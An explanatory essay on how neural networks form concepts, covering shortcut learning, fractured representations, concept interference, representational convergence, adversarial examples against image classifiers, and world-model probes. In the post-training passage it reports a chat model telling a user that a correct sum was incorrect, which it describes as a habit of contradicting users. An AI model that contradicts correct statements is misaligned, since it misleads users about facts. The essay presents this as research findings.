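Gradient descent strengthens any feature that lowers the loss, whether or not it is related to the concept the developer intended. Once one feature gives the right answers, little loss is left for another to remove. Under cross-entropy, the standard loss for classification, a training example pushes on the network's score with a strength proportional to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gives to the right answer. With two classes, *p* starts at about 0.5. If a shortcut raises *p* to 0.99, the push to learn anything more from that example becomes fifty times weaker.

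*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a 2020 experiment by Shah and colleagues in which networks relied on one feature and completely ignored another. Each training image had two halves. One class paired a handwritten 0 with a photograph of a car, and the other paired a handwritten 1 with a photograph of a truck. Either half was enough to identify the class, but the networks used only the digits, and replacing the photograph did not change their output. Larger networks, regularisation, adversarial training and combining several networks did not fix this. The 2026 work reports a method that does get networks to use the photographs, so the information was learnable. Because the original networks used only the digits, they would fail if the digits changed.

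Networks also learn simple features first. *Position* (2026), a paper that calls for more research on training dynamics, summarises evidence that networks first learn how classes differ on average, then which features vary together, and only later more complicated statistics. Early in training, a language model's predictions mostly reflect how common each word is, and then which words tend to follow which. The paper cautions that networks may instead favour frequent patterns, which may just happen to be simple in nature. Under either explanation, if a rare case depends on a particular feature, a network should learn that feature late or not at all.

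Hermann and colleagues also proved that a network with a single hidden layer of ReLU units must have some bias towards easily extracted features, such as large ones, though a linear network need not.

*Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) reports similar failures in models that were leading in late 2025, so the problem is not confined to small networks and small datasets. Asked "Is 5+8=13?", Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5+8=13. The model could evidently do the sum, but something about the phrasing triggered a habit of contradicting the user. Murray and colleagues attribute such errors to post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Developers assemble the data for this stage from separate sets, each meant to teach one behaviour, and each set has its own accidental patterns of wording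 and format.

Murray and colleagues built an automated search that combines features of prompts, such as a technical topic or a demand for a yes-or-no answer, and keeps the combinations that produce the worst responses. When the search looked for unwarranted contradictions, 52% of its final examples from Haiku 4.5 contained them, compared with 23% for GPT-5.1 and 9% for the larger Claude Opus 4.5. Because the search was designed to find failures, these figures don't measure how often users encounter them. Most of the failures persisted after rephrasing, so they did not depend on exact wording. In Tülu 3, a model with public training data, the researchers traced many of the failures to particular correlations in that data.

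### Two networks that draw the same skull

Shortcut learning concerns which feature a network uses. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) makes a broader claim about how networks organise information, called the fractured entangled representation hypothesis. A representation is fractured if a single concept is split into disconnected pieces that the network uses in different contexts, for instance one mechanism for counting bricks and another for counting apples. It is entangled if things that should be independent affect each other, for instance if changing the hair colour in a generated portrait also changes the leaves in the background. Kumar and colleagues compare the result to spaghetti code, full of copied logic and special cases. The opposite is a unified factored representation, in which each concept appears once and can change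 without affecting the others.

Their main evidence comes from networks that each draw one picture. The network receives the coordinates of a pixel and its distance from the centre, and outputs that pixel's colour. Running it on every pixel produces the picture. Each neuron's output can be plotted the same way, so a researcher can see everything the network computes as a set of small images.

One of the networks, which draws a skull, came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. A visitor saw 15 pictures and chose one or more as parents, and an evolutionary algorithm then altered the networks that drew them to produce the next generation. Visitors didn't need a particular picture in mind. The skull's ancestors became symmetric long before they looked like a skull, and passed through a face-like stage with eyes and a mouth.

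Kumar and colleagues rebuilt the evolved network in a layered form that computes the same function, gave a copy new random weights, and trained it by gradient descent to reproduce the skull. The two networks produce pictures that look identical, but their neurons represent the skull differently. In the evolved network, left–right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and distinct neurons correspond to the outline, eyes, nose and mouth. In the trained network, the internal images are irregular patchworks, and symmetry appears only in the final output.

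They then varied one weight at a time. In the evolved network, one weight opened and closed the mouth and another made the skull wink, and the image generally remained a skull. In the trained network, every weight they varied produced a meaningless distortion that broke the symmetry. Kumar and colleagues found the same contrast when they moved along random directions in the space of weights, which favour no particular axes. They ran this test because a concept can lie along a combination of neurons, so the trained network might be just as orderly when viewed along other axes.

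Gradient descent itself may not be the cause. Earlier researchers gave the same evolutionary algorithm a Picbreeder image as a fixed target, with no people choosing images, and it produced bloated networks. Kumar and colleagues therefore suspect that the cause is the direct pursuit of a single objective. Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) found in *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* that the wiring also matters. They kept the evolved network's sparse connections, reset its other weights and trained it by gradient descent, which produced partly symmetric, reusable features. They could also start from a dense network and repeatedly remove near-duplicate neurons, which in one case reduced the number of weights from 5,477 to 343.

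Do and colleagues scored the networks by changing each weight slightly and using a vision–language model to check whether the picture still showed the same object. Networks pruned by removing duplicates scored above zero, while networks with the same number of weights pruned by three standard methods scored exactly zero. The score peaked at a different number of layers for each picture and was lower with more or fewer layers. Gradient descent can evidently reach an orderly solution, but in these experiments it did so only within a narrow range of designs.

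In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) changed the loss instead. They trained a second, small network to compress the activations of the network drawing the image, and added a penalty to the loss when those activations were hard to compress. Networks trained this way to draw a Picbreeder butterfly had visibly more symmetric neurons, though not on every run, and they made slight errors in the butterfly's body.

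They also tried the penalty on small transformers learning division modulo 97, a kind of arithmetic in which numbers wrap around after 96. Networks often memorise the half of such problems they are trained on and solve the other half only much later, a delay known as grokking. The best version of the penalty cut the median time to solve the unseen half from 98,000 training steps to 8,000. The unseen problems were a random half of the same set, so the experiment shows faster learning of the general rule but does not test the rule on unfamiliar kinds of problem.

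### How far the skull extends to large models

The skull experiment has no unfamiliar inputs, because both networks were fitted to the whole picture and reproduce every pixel correctly. It changes the networks' weights rather than their inputs, which is closer to what happens in further training, so the result is most relevant to how well a network can adapt. Kumar and colleagues' claim about new inputs needs a further argument. When training examples are plentiful, a network can fit each fragment of a fractured concept separately. But when examples are sparse, it has to apply a principle it learned elsewhere, and a fractured network may have no general version of that principle.

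The comparison also favours evolution in one respect. A small, orderly network had already produced the target picture, so an orderly solution was certain to exist. Nobody knows whether concepts such as "deception" or "justice" have one. A network that learns only one picture also has no second task that could benefit from shared representations. In Park's experiments with city coordinates, such sharing appeared when there were several tasks.

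Kumar and colleagues present the image networks only as an analogy, call fracture in large models a possibility, and describe the behaviour of language models as suggestive. GPT-3, for example, correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in all three trials, but gave 10 as the total of 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese every time. GPT-4o could replace the first, third, fifth and seventh numbers in a list but failed to do the same with the words of a sentence. GPT-4o's image generator added an extra thumb to a man's hand but not to an ape's.

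These cases are hard to interpret. Each prompt was tried only three times, and replacing words in a sentence differs from replacing numbers, since a model that has learned to write grammatical English will tend to repair the sentence. GPT-4 also added the chickens, ducks and geese correctly. Kumar and colleagues reply that such a fix may only reflect better coverage, with the underlying representation still fractured. That is possible, but then correct answers can hardly count against the hypothesis, so the evidence has to come from inside the models. Kumar and colleagues cite work of this kind, which found that language models do arithmetic with collections of partial rules. Other researchers have found similar heuristics in models that predict planetary orbits.

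### Predicting errors from the angles between concepts

If entanglement causes errors, it should be possible to predict which combinations of concepts a model will get wrong. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this for several language models in *Adversarial Concept Search*. A model represents more concepts than its activations have dimensions, so the concept directions cannot all be at right angles to one another. Suppose two directions of length 1 have a cosine of 0.6. When only one of the concepts is present, projecting the activation onto the other direction gives 0.6 instead of 0.

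Later layers could in principle correct for the overlap, but the correction also magnifies any noise. For two directions at an angle θ, the noise grows by a factor of 1/sin θ, which is 1.25 at a cosine of 0.6 and 3.2 at 0.95. Lu and colleagues therefore predicted more errors when the concepts in a question lie close together. They measured this as

interference = maxᵢ (1/n) · Σⱼ≠ᵢ |cos(aᵢ, aⱼ)|,

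where a₁ to aₙ are the directions relevant to the question. The formula finds the direction that overlaps most with the rest. With only two directions, it is half the absolute value of their cosine.

In one test, the models answered two-step questions, such as what year the author of *1984* was born. Lu and colleagues kept only questions for which the model could answer each step alone. They took the directions from its activations on those separate steps, so they could make the prediction without running the combined question. For Llama-3.2-3B, a small model from Meta, accuracy fell as interference rose, with a correlation of −0.855. This correlation was calculated across groups of questions with similar interference, so the prediction for any single question is less certain. Interference also predicted accuracy for two other models, and for small transformers that followed made-up commands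 such as "jump twice".

In a third test, which paired facts with languages, Lu and colleagues used a model's activations on an English question and on ordinary text in another language, such as Spanish, to predict whether the model would answer the question correctly in that language. Their predictions beat the baseline for every language and model except Chinese on Qwen2.5-14B, possibly because that model's bilingual training lets it store facts directly in Chinese.

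This is better evidence about large models than the skull, because it concerns real language models and new combinations of familiar parts. But it supports only half of the hypothesis. Lu and colleagues found concepts that combine reliably when their directions are nearly at right angles, which would be surprising if every concept were a set of fragments tied to particular contexts. They also did not test whether moving the directions apart removed the errors, so some other property of closely related concepts could explain part of the pattern.

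Ponde, Agarwal and Banerjee (2026), in *Are You Thinking What I'm Thinking?*, used a rougher measure on two image classifiers. They averaged the activations for 100 images of a concept and checked how far individual images departed from that average. Images of cats, dogs and cars stayed close to it. Microscope images and rangoli, a South Asian decorative art, were much more scattered, and neither was a class in the training data. Within a class, Turkish streets departed from the average for Indian ones, but standing and sleeping cats showed no such difference. The study did not test whether the scattered concepts would cause errors in a task that needed them, and rangoli may simply vary more than cats do.

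### Can more data repair a patchwork?

Kumar and colleagues think that more data might lead a network to replace its patchwork with a unified concept. A network that had to draw trillions of skulls might eventually learn a single representation of symmetry and use it for all of them, and they suggest that GPT-4 may have unified its ways of adding similarly. They still worry about the frontier of knowledge, where data will always be scarce. AI systems have since solved long-standing open problems in mathematics, which is evidence against the strongest form of that worry.

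Geirhos and colleagues had warned that shortcuts rarely disappear when a dataset merely grows, because the same accidental regularities recur in the larger version. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, explain when growth helps and when it does harm. They treat a network as if it sought the shortest total description of its training labels. For *N* examples, each candidate rule costs

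bits to describe the rule + *N* × extra bits per label,

where the extra bits measure how much worse the rule predicts than the best possible one. A simple rule is cheap to describe but pays more for every example.

Their test images showed coloured handwritten digits, and the task was to say whether the digit was below or above 5. The data came from several environments, in which colour was related to the answer in different ways. Each image also carried a small watermark that revealed its environment to any network that had memorised the patterns. Suppose a rule based on colour takes 100 bits to describe and needs 0.3 extra bits per label, a rule based on the digit's shape takes 1,000 bits and needs 0.05 extra bits per label, and a rule that also uses the watermarks takes 10,000 bits and needs no extra bits.

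| Training examples | Colour rule, total bits | Shape rule, total bits | Watermark rule, total bits | Cheapest rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 400 | 1,050 | 10,000 | colour |
| 10,000 | 3,100 | 1,500 | 10,000 | shape |
| 1,000,000 | 300,100 | 51,000 | 10,000 | watermark |

With these invented numbers, the network should learn the shape rule when it has between 3,600 and 180,000 training examples. It should learn a crude shortcut with fewer examples, and with more, an elaborate shortcut that predicts the training data even better than the shape rule but fails in an environment with new watermarks. Marty and colleagues report that real networks switched between features in the predicted order, though on images built for the purpose. Nobody has found the corresponding thresholds for a concept in a large language model.

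Training on more varied data helps more dependably than training on more data. In Marty and colleagues' account, a wider range of environments makes the colour rule predict worse, so the network needs less data to stop using it. Lu and colleagues found something similar when they kept the number of training examples at 100,000 and varied the share of their possible made-up commands that these covered, from 4% to 80%. With wider coverage, the models represented concepts in more evenly spread directions and did better on new combinations.

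### Untidy networks that work

A network can be disordered inside and still behave reliably. The trained skull network is a patchwork, but it gives the correct output for every input it was trained on. When Claude adds 36 and 59, it relies partly on a rough estimate of the size of the answer. This differs from the textbook method, but enough overlapping rules of this kind can cover a domain very well.

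A researcher can also misjudge how orderly a network is. According to *Representation biases* (2025), simple features and those learned early account for a disproportionate share of the variation in a network's activations, so common methods of analysis mostly reveal these, even when the network also computes harder ones. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) describes an experiment in which networks learned the harder of two features first. This narrowed the gap between the two, but the easy feature still accounted for more of the variation. An analysis of the largest patterns could therefore miss a concept the network has learned well. Kumar and colleagues avoid this particular problem because they change the network's weights and look at the effect on its output.

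This defence of untidy networks is strongest for a model that will not change and whose many rules already cover the cases it will be given, and weaker for a model that developers will keep fine-tuning. If a network has separate mechanisms for arithmetic in physics and in calculus, to use Kumar and colleagues' example, then teaching it a better method in calculus does not change the physics mechanism.

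## The view that human and machine concepts agree only under shared conditions

Networks and people often agree about what a picture shows. According to the natural abstraction hypothesis, this agreement comes from the structure of the world, so it should last in new conditions. On an intermediate view, the agreement is real but depends on the data, senses, architecture and training pressures that the learners share. It can fail if one of these changes, or if someone searches for cases where the learners differ.

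### Convergence and contingency

Sharks, dolphins and ichthyosaurs (extinct marine reptiles) evolved similar bodies from very different-looking ancestors, which biologists call convergent evolution. All of them had to swim fast without wasting energy, and few body shapes allow that. The shared shape also depends on having a spine, which evolved only once. Squid have no spine, and they look nothing like sharks even though they hunt in the same water. Biologists call this kind of dependence contingency.

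*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, an online essay from May 2026, proposes that learners arrive at the same concept when they have similar data and similar pressures, and when few good solutions exist. One pressure is universal because computation uses energy, so every learner benefits from concepts that compress its data. An atom-by-atom description of an apple involves about 10²⁵ quantities, but a handful, such as position and momentum, are often enough. The essay therefore predicts that visiting aliens would share arithmetic, geometry and a rough idea of objects with people. They would probably share "liquid" and "container" if they lived at a similar physical scale, and "chair" and "money" if they had studied Earth.

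The essay accepts that many learners converge, but does not infer that their concepts come mainly from the world. Unlike the natural abstraction hypothesis, it predicts that two learners can agree on nearly all ordinary cases and still have different concepts, and that the differences appear under a new architecture, a new training objective or strong optimisation.

### Can anyone tell the two hypotheses apart?

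The essay's first commenter objected that it does not explain how a concept that reflects the world would differ from one shared by learners under similar pressures. The commenter thought the relevant pressures, to predict well and to save time and memory, are nearly universal. If those pressures are enough to produce convergence, the two hypotheses make the same predictions. Their predictions differ only if convergence also requires learners to share something less universal, such as similar goals.

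The post *Abstractions are not Natural* argues that human and machine concepts agree only under shared conditions, using an imaginary game on a 6-by-6 grid of black and white squares. A player moves around the grid and can flip the colour of any square. One player scores points for black squares in the top half and white squares in the bottom half. Another scores points for white squares around the rim and black squares in the central block. Both players see the whole grid and have to use a short program. The first player needs the concepts "top half" and "bottom half", the second needs "rim" and "centre", and neither needs the other's concepts.

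In the comments, a defender of the natural abstraction hypothesis agreed that a failure to converge under different goals or pressures would count against it, but only if the systems were capable and general-purpose, because a narrow system can manage with a few natural concepts while a general one needs almost all of them. People cannot see infrared light or radio waves, for example, but both became useful concepts as human capabilities grew. Another commenter noted that if the two players shared one board, each would need the other's concepts to predict the other's moves.

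The hypotheses differ about capable systems. If concepts are natural, agreement should depend less on shared goals and senses as systems become more general, whereas that dependence should remain if concepts are merely convergent. But nobody has specified how general a system must be before a failure to converge counts as evidence against natural concepts, so a defender of that hypothesis can always reply that the system was too narrow.

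### A world at human scale

Today's large models are poorly suited to this test because their training data are so similar. Some critics of the Platonic representation hypothesis conclude that models are converging on the human-scale world as human instruments record it, which may differ from the underlying structure of reality. Cameras mostly record the narrow band of light that human eyes detect, and people choose what to photograph and describe it in human categories. An image model and a language model may both form a concept of a car simply because people photograph cars and write about them. Adding satellite images, medical scans and protein structures would broaden the data, but people also designed the instruments that collect these data and decided where to point them.

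The critics also use physics to argue against the hope that enough data would lead every learner to one unified account. Physicists use different theories at different scales, and the theories do not always join smoothly. Ray optics, which treats light as travelling in lines, predicts infinite brightness where the rays bunch together. Fine fringes actually appear there, and explaining them requires wave theory as well as ray optics. A model trained only on data about galaxies or protein folding might similarly form concepts with no everyday counterpart.

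The point about data is a good criticism of the existing evidence, but it does not show that the resulting concepts are parochial. Physicists have repeatedly had to give up human-scale intuitions because of measurements from human instruments, so data that people collect can contain structure they did not expect.

The argument from physics has less bearing on reliability. A lens designer who knows where ray optics fails can depend on it, even though it is not the final account of light. The critics also point out that temperature has a different microscopic basis in a gas of molecules than in radiation. This seems to support the opposing view, because a summary that works for both is unusually general. The critics' most testable claim is that models trained at very different scales would form different concepts, and testing it would require models with almost no shared data.

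Using agreement as evidence also raises what philosophers call the disjunction problem. On the pictures of cows in meadows, networks would agree perfectly whether they represented "cow", "grass" or "cow or grass". *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that the similarity measures used to support the Platonic hypothesis cannot resolve this problem.

### Which agreement survives a correction for chance

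Those measures can also overstate how much networks agree. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identified two ways in which network size alone raises similarity scores.

One is width, the number of activations *d* that a network produces for each input. If two unrelated networks of the same width produce pure noise for *n* inputs, the simple version of CKA described earlier should be 0, but it is roughly *d*/(*n* + *d*). With 1,024 inputs, that is 0.17 for networks with 205 activations and 0.89 for networks with 8,192. Real activations are less random than this, so the effect is usually smaller.

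Greater depth can also raise the reported similarity between two networks by chance, because researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer networks have 144 pairs of layers, and two 48-layer networks have 2,304, which gives more chances for a high score.

To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the inputs for one network, so that a picture of a dog might be paired with a caption about a bridge, and recalculated the best match. Many shuffles show what scores chance alone produces. They then took a threshold τ that chance exceeds at most 5% of the time and rescaled the real score *s*:

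calibrated score = (*s* − τ) / (1 − τ), or 0 if *s* is below τ.

If τ is 0.5, for example, a raw score of 0.6 becomes 0.2, while a perfect score stays at 1.

Gröger and colleagues applied the correction to 204 pairings of a vision model with a language model, using 1,024 images and their accompanying text. Before the correction, CKA rose with the language model's ability (correlation 0.86). Afterwards, the correlation was 0.45, and they saw no systematic increase in the scores. Other measures that compare the whole arrangement of the inputs also lost their trend.

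A local measure still had a correlation near 0.85 with language ability after the correction. For each image, this measure compares the ten nearest images in the vision model's activations with the ten nearest texts in the language model's, and counts the items that appear in both lists. By chance, the lists would share about 1% of their items. As language ability rose, the models agreed more about which items are neighbours, but not about how far apart the neighbours are. Gröger and colleagues call this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis, and found the same pattern between video and language models.

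This weakens the evidence for global convergence between vision and language without ruling it out. The correlation of 0.45 is still above zero, and the team says it reports the presence or absence of evidence, not proof. The result also does not affect some of the earlier findings. Hu and colleagues had corrected for chance when they found that more capable language models were more alike. Park's city networks all had the same architecture, so size cannot explain why training on more tasks made them more similar. Perhaps similar learners agree globally while dissimilar ones agree only locally, which would fit the convergent abstraction hypothesis well.

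In *Do AI systems learn the same view of the world?* (2026), a news article from EPFL, the Swiss university where the team did much of this work, Gröger says the remaining global differences matter for alignment. The test also measured agreement about neighbours only among ordinary captioned images. A network that groups cats with cats in these images can still disagree with people about the vast number of possible images that nobody has photographed.

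### Small changes that split machine from human judgement

An adversarial example is an input altered to make a network give a wrong answer. In a common test, each colour value in an image, on a scale from 0 to 255, may change by at most 8. A person and a network that agree on ordinary photographs can disagree on the altered ones. For example, the person still sees an apple, perhaps with faint noise, but the network confidently outputs "toaster".

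The following example shows why a network that copes well with noise can fail this test. A 32-by-32 colour image has 3,072 colour values. In this example, each value is scaled to run from 0 to 1 and contributes to the network's score for "toaster" with a weight of either 0.02 or −0.02. The network labels the image "toaster" if that score rises by 1. Every value then changes by 8/255, or about 0.031.

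| How the direction of each change is chosen | Typical change in the "toaster" score |
| --- | --- |
| At random | 0.035 up or down |
| To raise the score | 1.93 up |

Chosen changes have about 55 times the effect of random ones (the square root of 3,072) because they add up, while random changes mostly cancel out. This is true even though no single value changes by more than before. Random noise of this size would essentially never produce a "toaster", but the attack succeeds every time.

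For small changes to an image, a real network often behaves somewhat like a simple sum. An attacker can find pixel changes that shift the score by using the same calculus that trains the network, but computing how the score depends on the pixels instead of the weights. A concept can therefore pass tests on fog, sketches and odd backgrounds, which nobody chose for their effect on the score, and still fail under attack. Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, describe this as the difference between agreement on most cases and agreement on all cases.

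*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* notes that human and machine concepts also diverge when someone, even without malicious intent, searches for the image that a network scores as most apple-like. The search selects for anything that raises the score, including the network's errors.

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, tried to measure how wide a range of images a network will confidently assign to a class. They started from random noise and adjusted it until a network was more than 90% confident that it showed, for example, a cat. The resulting images still looked like noise to people and varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible dimensions, whereas natural photographs of a class varied in about 10 by the same measure. CLIP, the image–text model, gave similar results, and nonsense text matched as wide a range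 of images as "a photo of a bedroom" did.

Across 18 networks, those that resisted attacks better had fewer such dimensions, but even the most robust had about 250. The search produced a recognisable horse, dog or deer only in the most robust networks, and only for a few classes with the fewest dimensions.

Salvatore and colleagues attribute adversarial examples to the excess dimensions, but their method makes this hard to establish. Each search started from noise and stopped as soon as the network was confident. If a network needs only a slight change to become confident, the final images will vary almost as much as the original noise. The number of dimensions may therefore be mostly another measure of how easily the search succeeds, not the reason it succeeds.

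### Classifiers that receive several resolutions at once

If human-like concepts depend on particular conditions, researchers may be able to supply the missing ones. Fort and Lakshminarayanan took inspiration from the eye, which moves constantly and sees most of a scene blurred. Their classifier receives four copies of each image at once, at resolutions of 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels a side, with random noise and small shifts in position, contrast and colour.

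They also noticed that an attack that changes a network's output from "dog" to "car" barely affects most of its earlier layers, where a probe still detects "dog". They therefore combined predictions from many layers with a rule called CrossMax, which prevents one overconfident layer from dominating the result. Under a standard suite of attacks, their best version without special training against attacks correctly classified about 72% of images in CIFAR-10, a set of small images in 10 classes, and 48% in CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes.

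The remaining errors made more sense to people. The attack turned a cloud into a mountain by adding a dark outline and leaving the white areas as snow. It turned an elephant into a dinosaur by colouring it green and adding spikes. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* uses this as its main example and concludes that networks trained on internet images learn human-like concepts of mountains and elephants if the architecture makes them consistent across scales.

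Later evaluations undercut the robustness figures. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) found in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* that the randomness and CrossMax had hidden the directions an attacker needs without removing the weakness. They replaced CrossMax with a simple average, attacked that easier version while averaging over many random draws, and then used the resulting images against the original.

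The first version of this evaluation wrongly reported accuracy near zero because of a bug described in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025). The attack ran for up to 20 rounds, each starting from the already altered image, so a colour value could change by as much as 160 instead of 8. The figures below for the adapted attack come from the corrected version.

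| Test | CIFAR-10, correct under attack | CIFAR-100, correct under attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fort and Lakshminarayanan, best version, standard attacks | 72% | 48% |
| Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, public version, standard attacks | 62% | 48% |
| Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, public version, adapted attack | 11% | 14% |
| Fort, larger model, adapted attack (preliminary) | not reported | above 20% |

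The adapted attack used only 100 test images, but the drop is far too large to be explained by the small sample. An ordinary network scores about 0% on such tests, so the design helps a little.

These accuracies may understate how well the classifiers agree with people, because some altered images may look like something else to people too. Fort showed two of them to a lecture audience, who mostly chose the model's labels, "road" for an altered image of a house and "mountain" for one of the sea. This is weak evidence, since there were only two images and the audience chose from a short list of answers. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues found that some of their successful attacks made visual sense, such as one that gave a cat dog-like features, but others did not. They conclude that meaningful-looking changes do not guarantee robustness, contrary to the hypothesis that motivated the design.

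The case therefore supports only half of the essay's conclusion. Changing the architecture changed the concepts, which is evidence that concepts depend on the conditions under which they are learned. But the new concepts still differed from human ones in ways that a better search could exploit, so consistency across scales is not enough to make machine concepts converge with human ones.

### Robust networks under a wider search

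Adversarial training, which adds attacked images with their correct labels to the training data, works much better. By 2024, the best network trained this way classified about 74% of attacked CIFAR-10 images correctly. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, tested whether such networks also have human-like concepts.

The researchers took four robust classifiers and searched for images on which two of them disagreed. For example, one might output "lion" and the other "race car". The search adjusted the inputs to an image generator, which kept the results object-like but allowed far larger changes than the usual adversarial attacks. Sixty people then chose between the two labels, with ten people judging each of the 1,008 images.

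Each classifier matched people's choices between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time on the images that targeted it, whereas the majority view of the other participants predicted a person's choice about 86% of the time. The classifiers' average had to be 50% because the two classifiers disagreed about every image, so a person who agreed with one disagreed with the other. A classifier that shared the human concepts could still have matched people about as well as other people did, while its rivals did worse, but no classifier did clearly better than its rivals.

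On images that targeted other classifiers, the same four classifiers matched people 64.6% to 72.0% of the time. The design did not force these scores to be low, so they show a more general gap between robust networks and people. Optimisation counts as a separate kind of shift because a classifier did worse on images optimised against its own output than on equally strange images optimised against another classifier's. Testing it on images that were difficult for another network would have missed many of its errors.

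Reznik and colleagues could not run the same search against an individual person, so each person may have similar weaknesses that others don't share. They tested 17 other robust networks that had not been used to create the images. On average, these networks agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. The networks agreed with one another only 67.2% of the time, even though all were classifiers for the same standard set of photographs. Having the same categories and being designed to resist attacks was therefore not enough to give them the same concepts.

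## Whether accurate prediction brings a world model that carries over to new tasks

The classifiers that Reznik and colleagues tested sort pictures into a fixed list of categories. Many other networks, including language models, learn by predicting the next item in a sequence, and some researchers expect that predicting well enough forces a network to model whatever produces the sequence. The history of astronomy gives a reason to doubt this. In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler could predict a planet's position very accurately by fitting an ellipse to its orbit. Isaac Newton's laws later gave the same ellipses but also covered tides and cannonballs, which Kepler's geometry did not.

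*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether networks that predict orbits, as Kepler did, have also learned the laws that explain them, as Newton did. In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?*, Vafa explains that the question was whether AI has done this so far, not whether it could.

### Judging a network by how it adapts

A probe on a network's activations cannot show which information the network will rely on when it learns something new. Vafa and colleagues therefore watch it learn. When a learner has only a few examples, its guesses about all other cases reveal its inductive bias. If it has a world model, those guesses should follow the states of that world. They call their method an inductive bias probe, although it never looks at the activations. It has four steps:

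1. Postulate a world model, which assigns every input *x* to a state φ(*x*). In a board game, *x* could be a list of moves and φ(*x*) the position they lead to.
2. Invent a small dataset *D* whose outputs depend only on the state. In the simplest version, each state gets the label 0 or 1 at random, so two lists of moves that lead to the same position always share a label.
3. Fine-tune a copy of the network on *D* and record its outputs, m_D(*x*), for other inputs.
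4. Repeat this with many datasets and compare the outputs for pairs of inputs.

The comparison gives two scores. R-IB measures whether the network respects states, by giving the same output to inputs in the same state. D-IB measures whether it distinguishes states, by giving different outputs to inputs in different states:

R-IB = P( m_D(x) = m_D(x′), given that φ(x) = φ(x′) )

D-IB = P( m_D(x) ≠ m_D(x′), given that φ(x) ≠ φ(x′) )

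Both probabilities are averages over datasets and pairs of inputs. Suppose that inputs *a* and *b* share one state, that *c* and *d* share another, and that a network produces these outputs after fine-tuning on three datasets:

| Dataset | *a* | *b* | *c* | *d* | Same-state pairs with equal outputs | Different-state pairs with different outputs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 of 2 | 4 of 4 |
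| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 of 2 | 2 of 4 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 of 2 | 4 of 4 |
| All | | | | | 5 of 6 | 10 of 12 |

R-IB and D-IB are both 5/6 because the network makes only one mistake. In the second dataset, it treats *b* as if it belonged with *c* and *d*.

An oracle, meaning a learner that knows the true states, would always give *a* and *b* the same output, so its R-IB would be 1. Its D-IB would average 1/2 over many datasets, because the random labels of the two states match half the time. Vafa and colleagues rescale their published scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. They need both scores because a network that output 0 for everything would have a perfect R-IB.

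Quantities such as forces can take any value, so two outputs are rarely exactly equal. For these, the method measures how far apart the network's outputs for two inputs tend to be, and checks whether that distance grows and shrinks with the distance between an oracle's outputs.

### A network that predicts orbits

For the orbit experiment, Vafa and colleagues simulated 10 million solar systems, each with one to ten planets, and wrote each as a sequence of positions. They trained a transformer with 109 million weights to predict the next position. On solar systems outside its training data, its predictions had an R² above 0.9999. R² is the share of the variation that the predictions account for, so 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always predicting the average. Even 100 steps ahead, the model's mean squared error was about a thousand times smaller than the error from assuming the planet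 stayed still.

In Newtonian mechanics, the state of a system of bodies consists of their masses, relative positions and relative velocities, which determine how they will move relative to each other. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the network on 100 small datasets whose outputs were simple functions of these quantities. The network often gave similar outputs for very different states and different outputs for nearly identical ones, so it was not using the Newtonian state to extrapolate.

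They then tested it on a specific Newtonian quantity, the gravitational force on a planet. After fine-tuning on the true force at 1% of the points in our solar system's orbits, it predicted the remaining forces poorly. They also fine-tuned it on the strength of the force in thousands of other systems, then used symbolic regression to search for a short formula that fit its predictions. The correct law is F ∝ m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. For five samples of solar systems, the search returned five different formulas, including F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 · m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance, and F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁).

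Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network extrapolates as if each sample had a different law of gravity. The exact formulas matter little, because a search of this kind always returns a formula and tends to return an odd one when no simple formula fits. Although the formulas are good evidence that the predictions followed no simple law, they are weak evidence that the network had five different laws.

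One worry about the experiment is that a planet's mass has almost no effect on its own path, so no network could work out the force from the path alone. Vafa and colleagues addressed this by including two true force values from every test system in the fine-tuning data, which fixes the scale and leaves only the effect of distance to work out. They also repeated the experiment with pairs of bodies of similar mass. The search then returned F ∝ m₁/exp(r), which correctly falls with distance but is still the wrong law. With a simple oracle that received the true masses, positions and velocities, the search found the correct law in all five samples. This shows that the new task was easy for a learner that already had the right state, but not how hard it is to get that state from a list of positions.

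### Othello boards and positions on a line

Othello had been the best-known example of the opposite result. Two players take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board, and a player who traps a row of the opponent's discs between two of their own flips them. Othello-GPT is a network trained only on lists of moves. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts that researchers could read the whole board from the network's activations. When they edited this internal board, the network predicted moves that were legal on the edited board.

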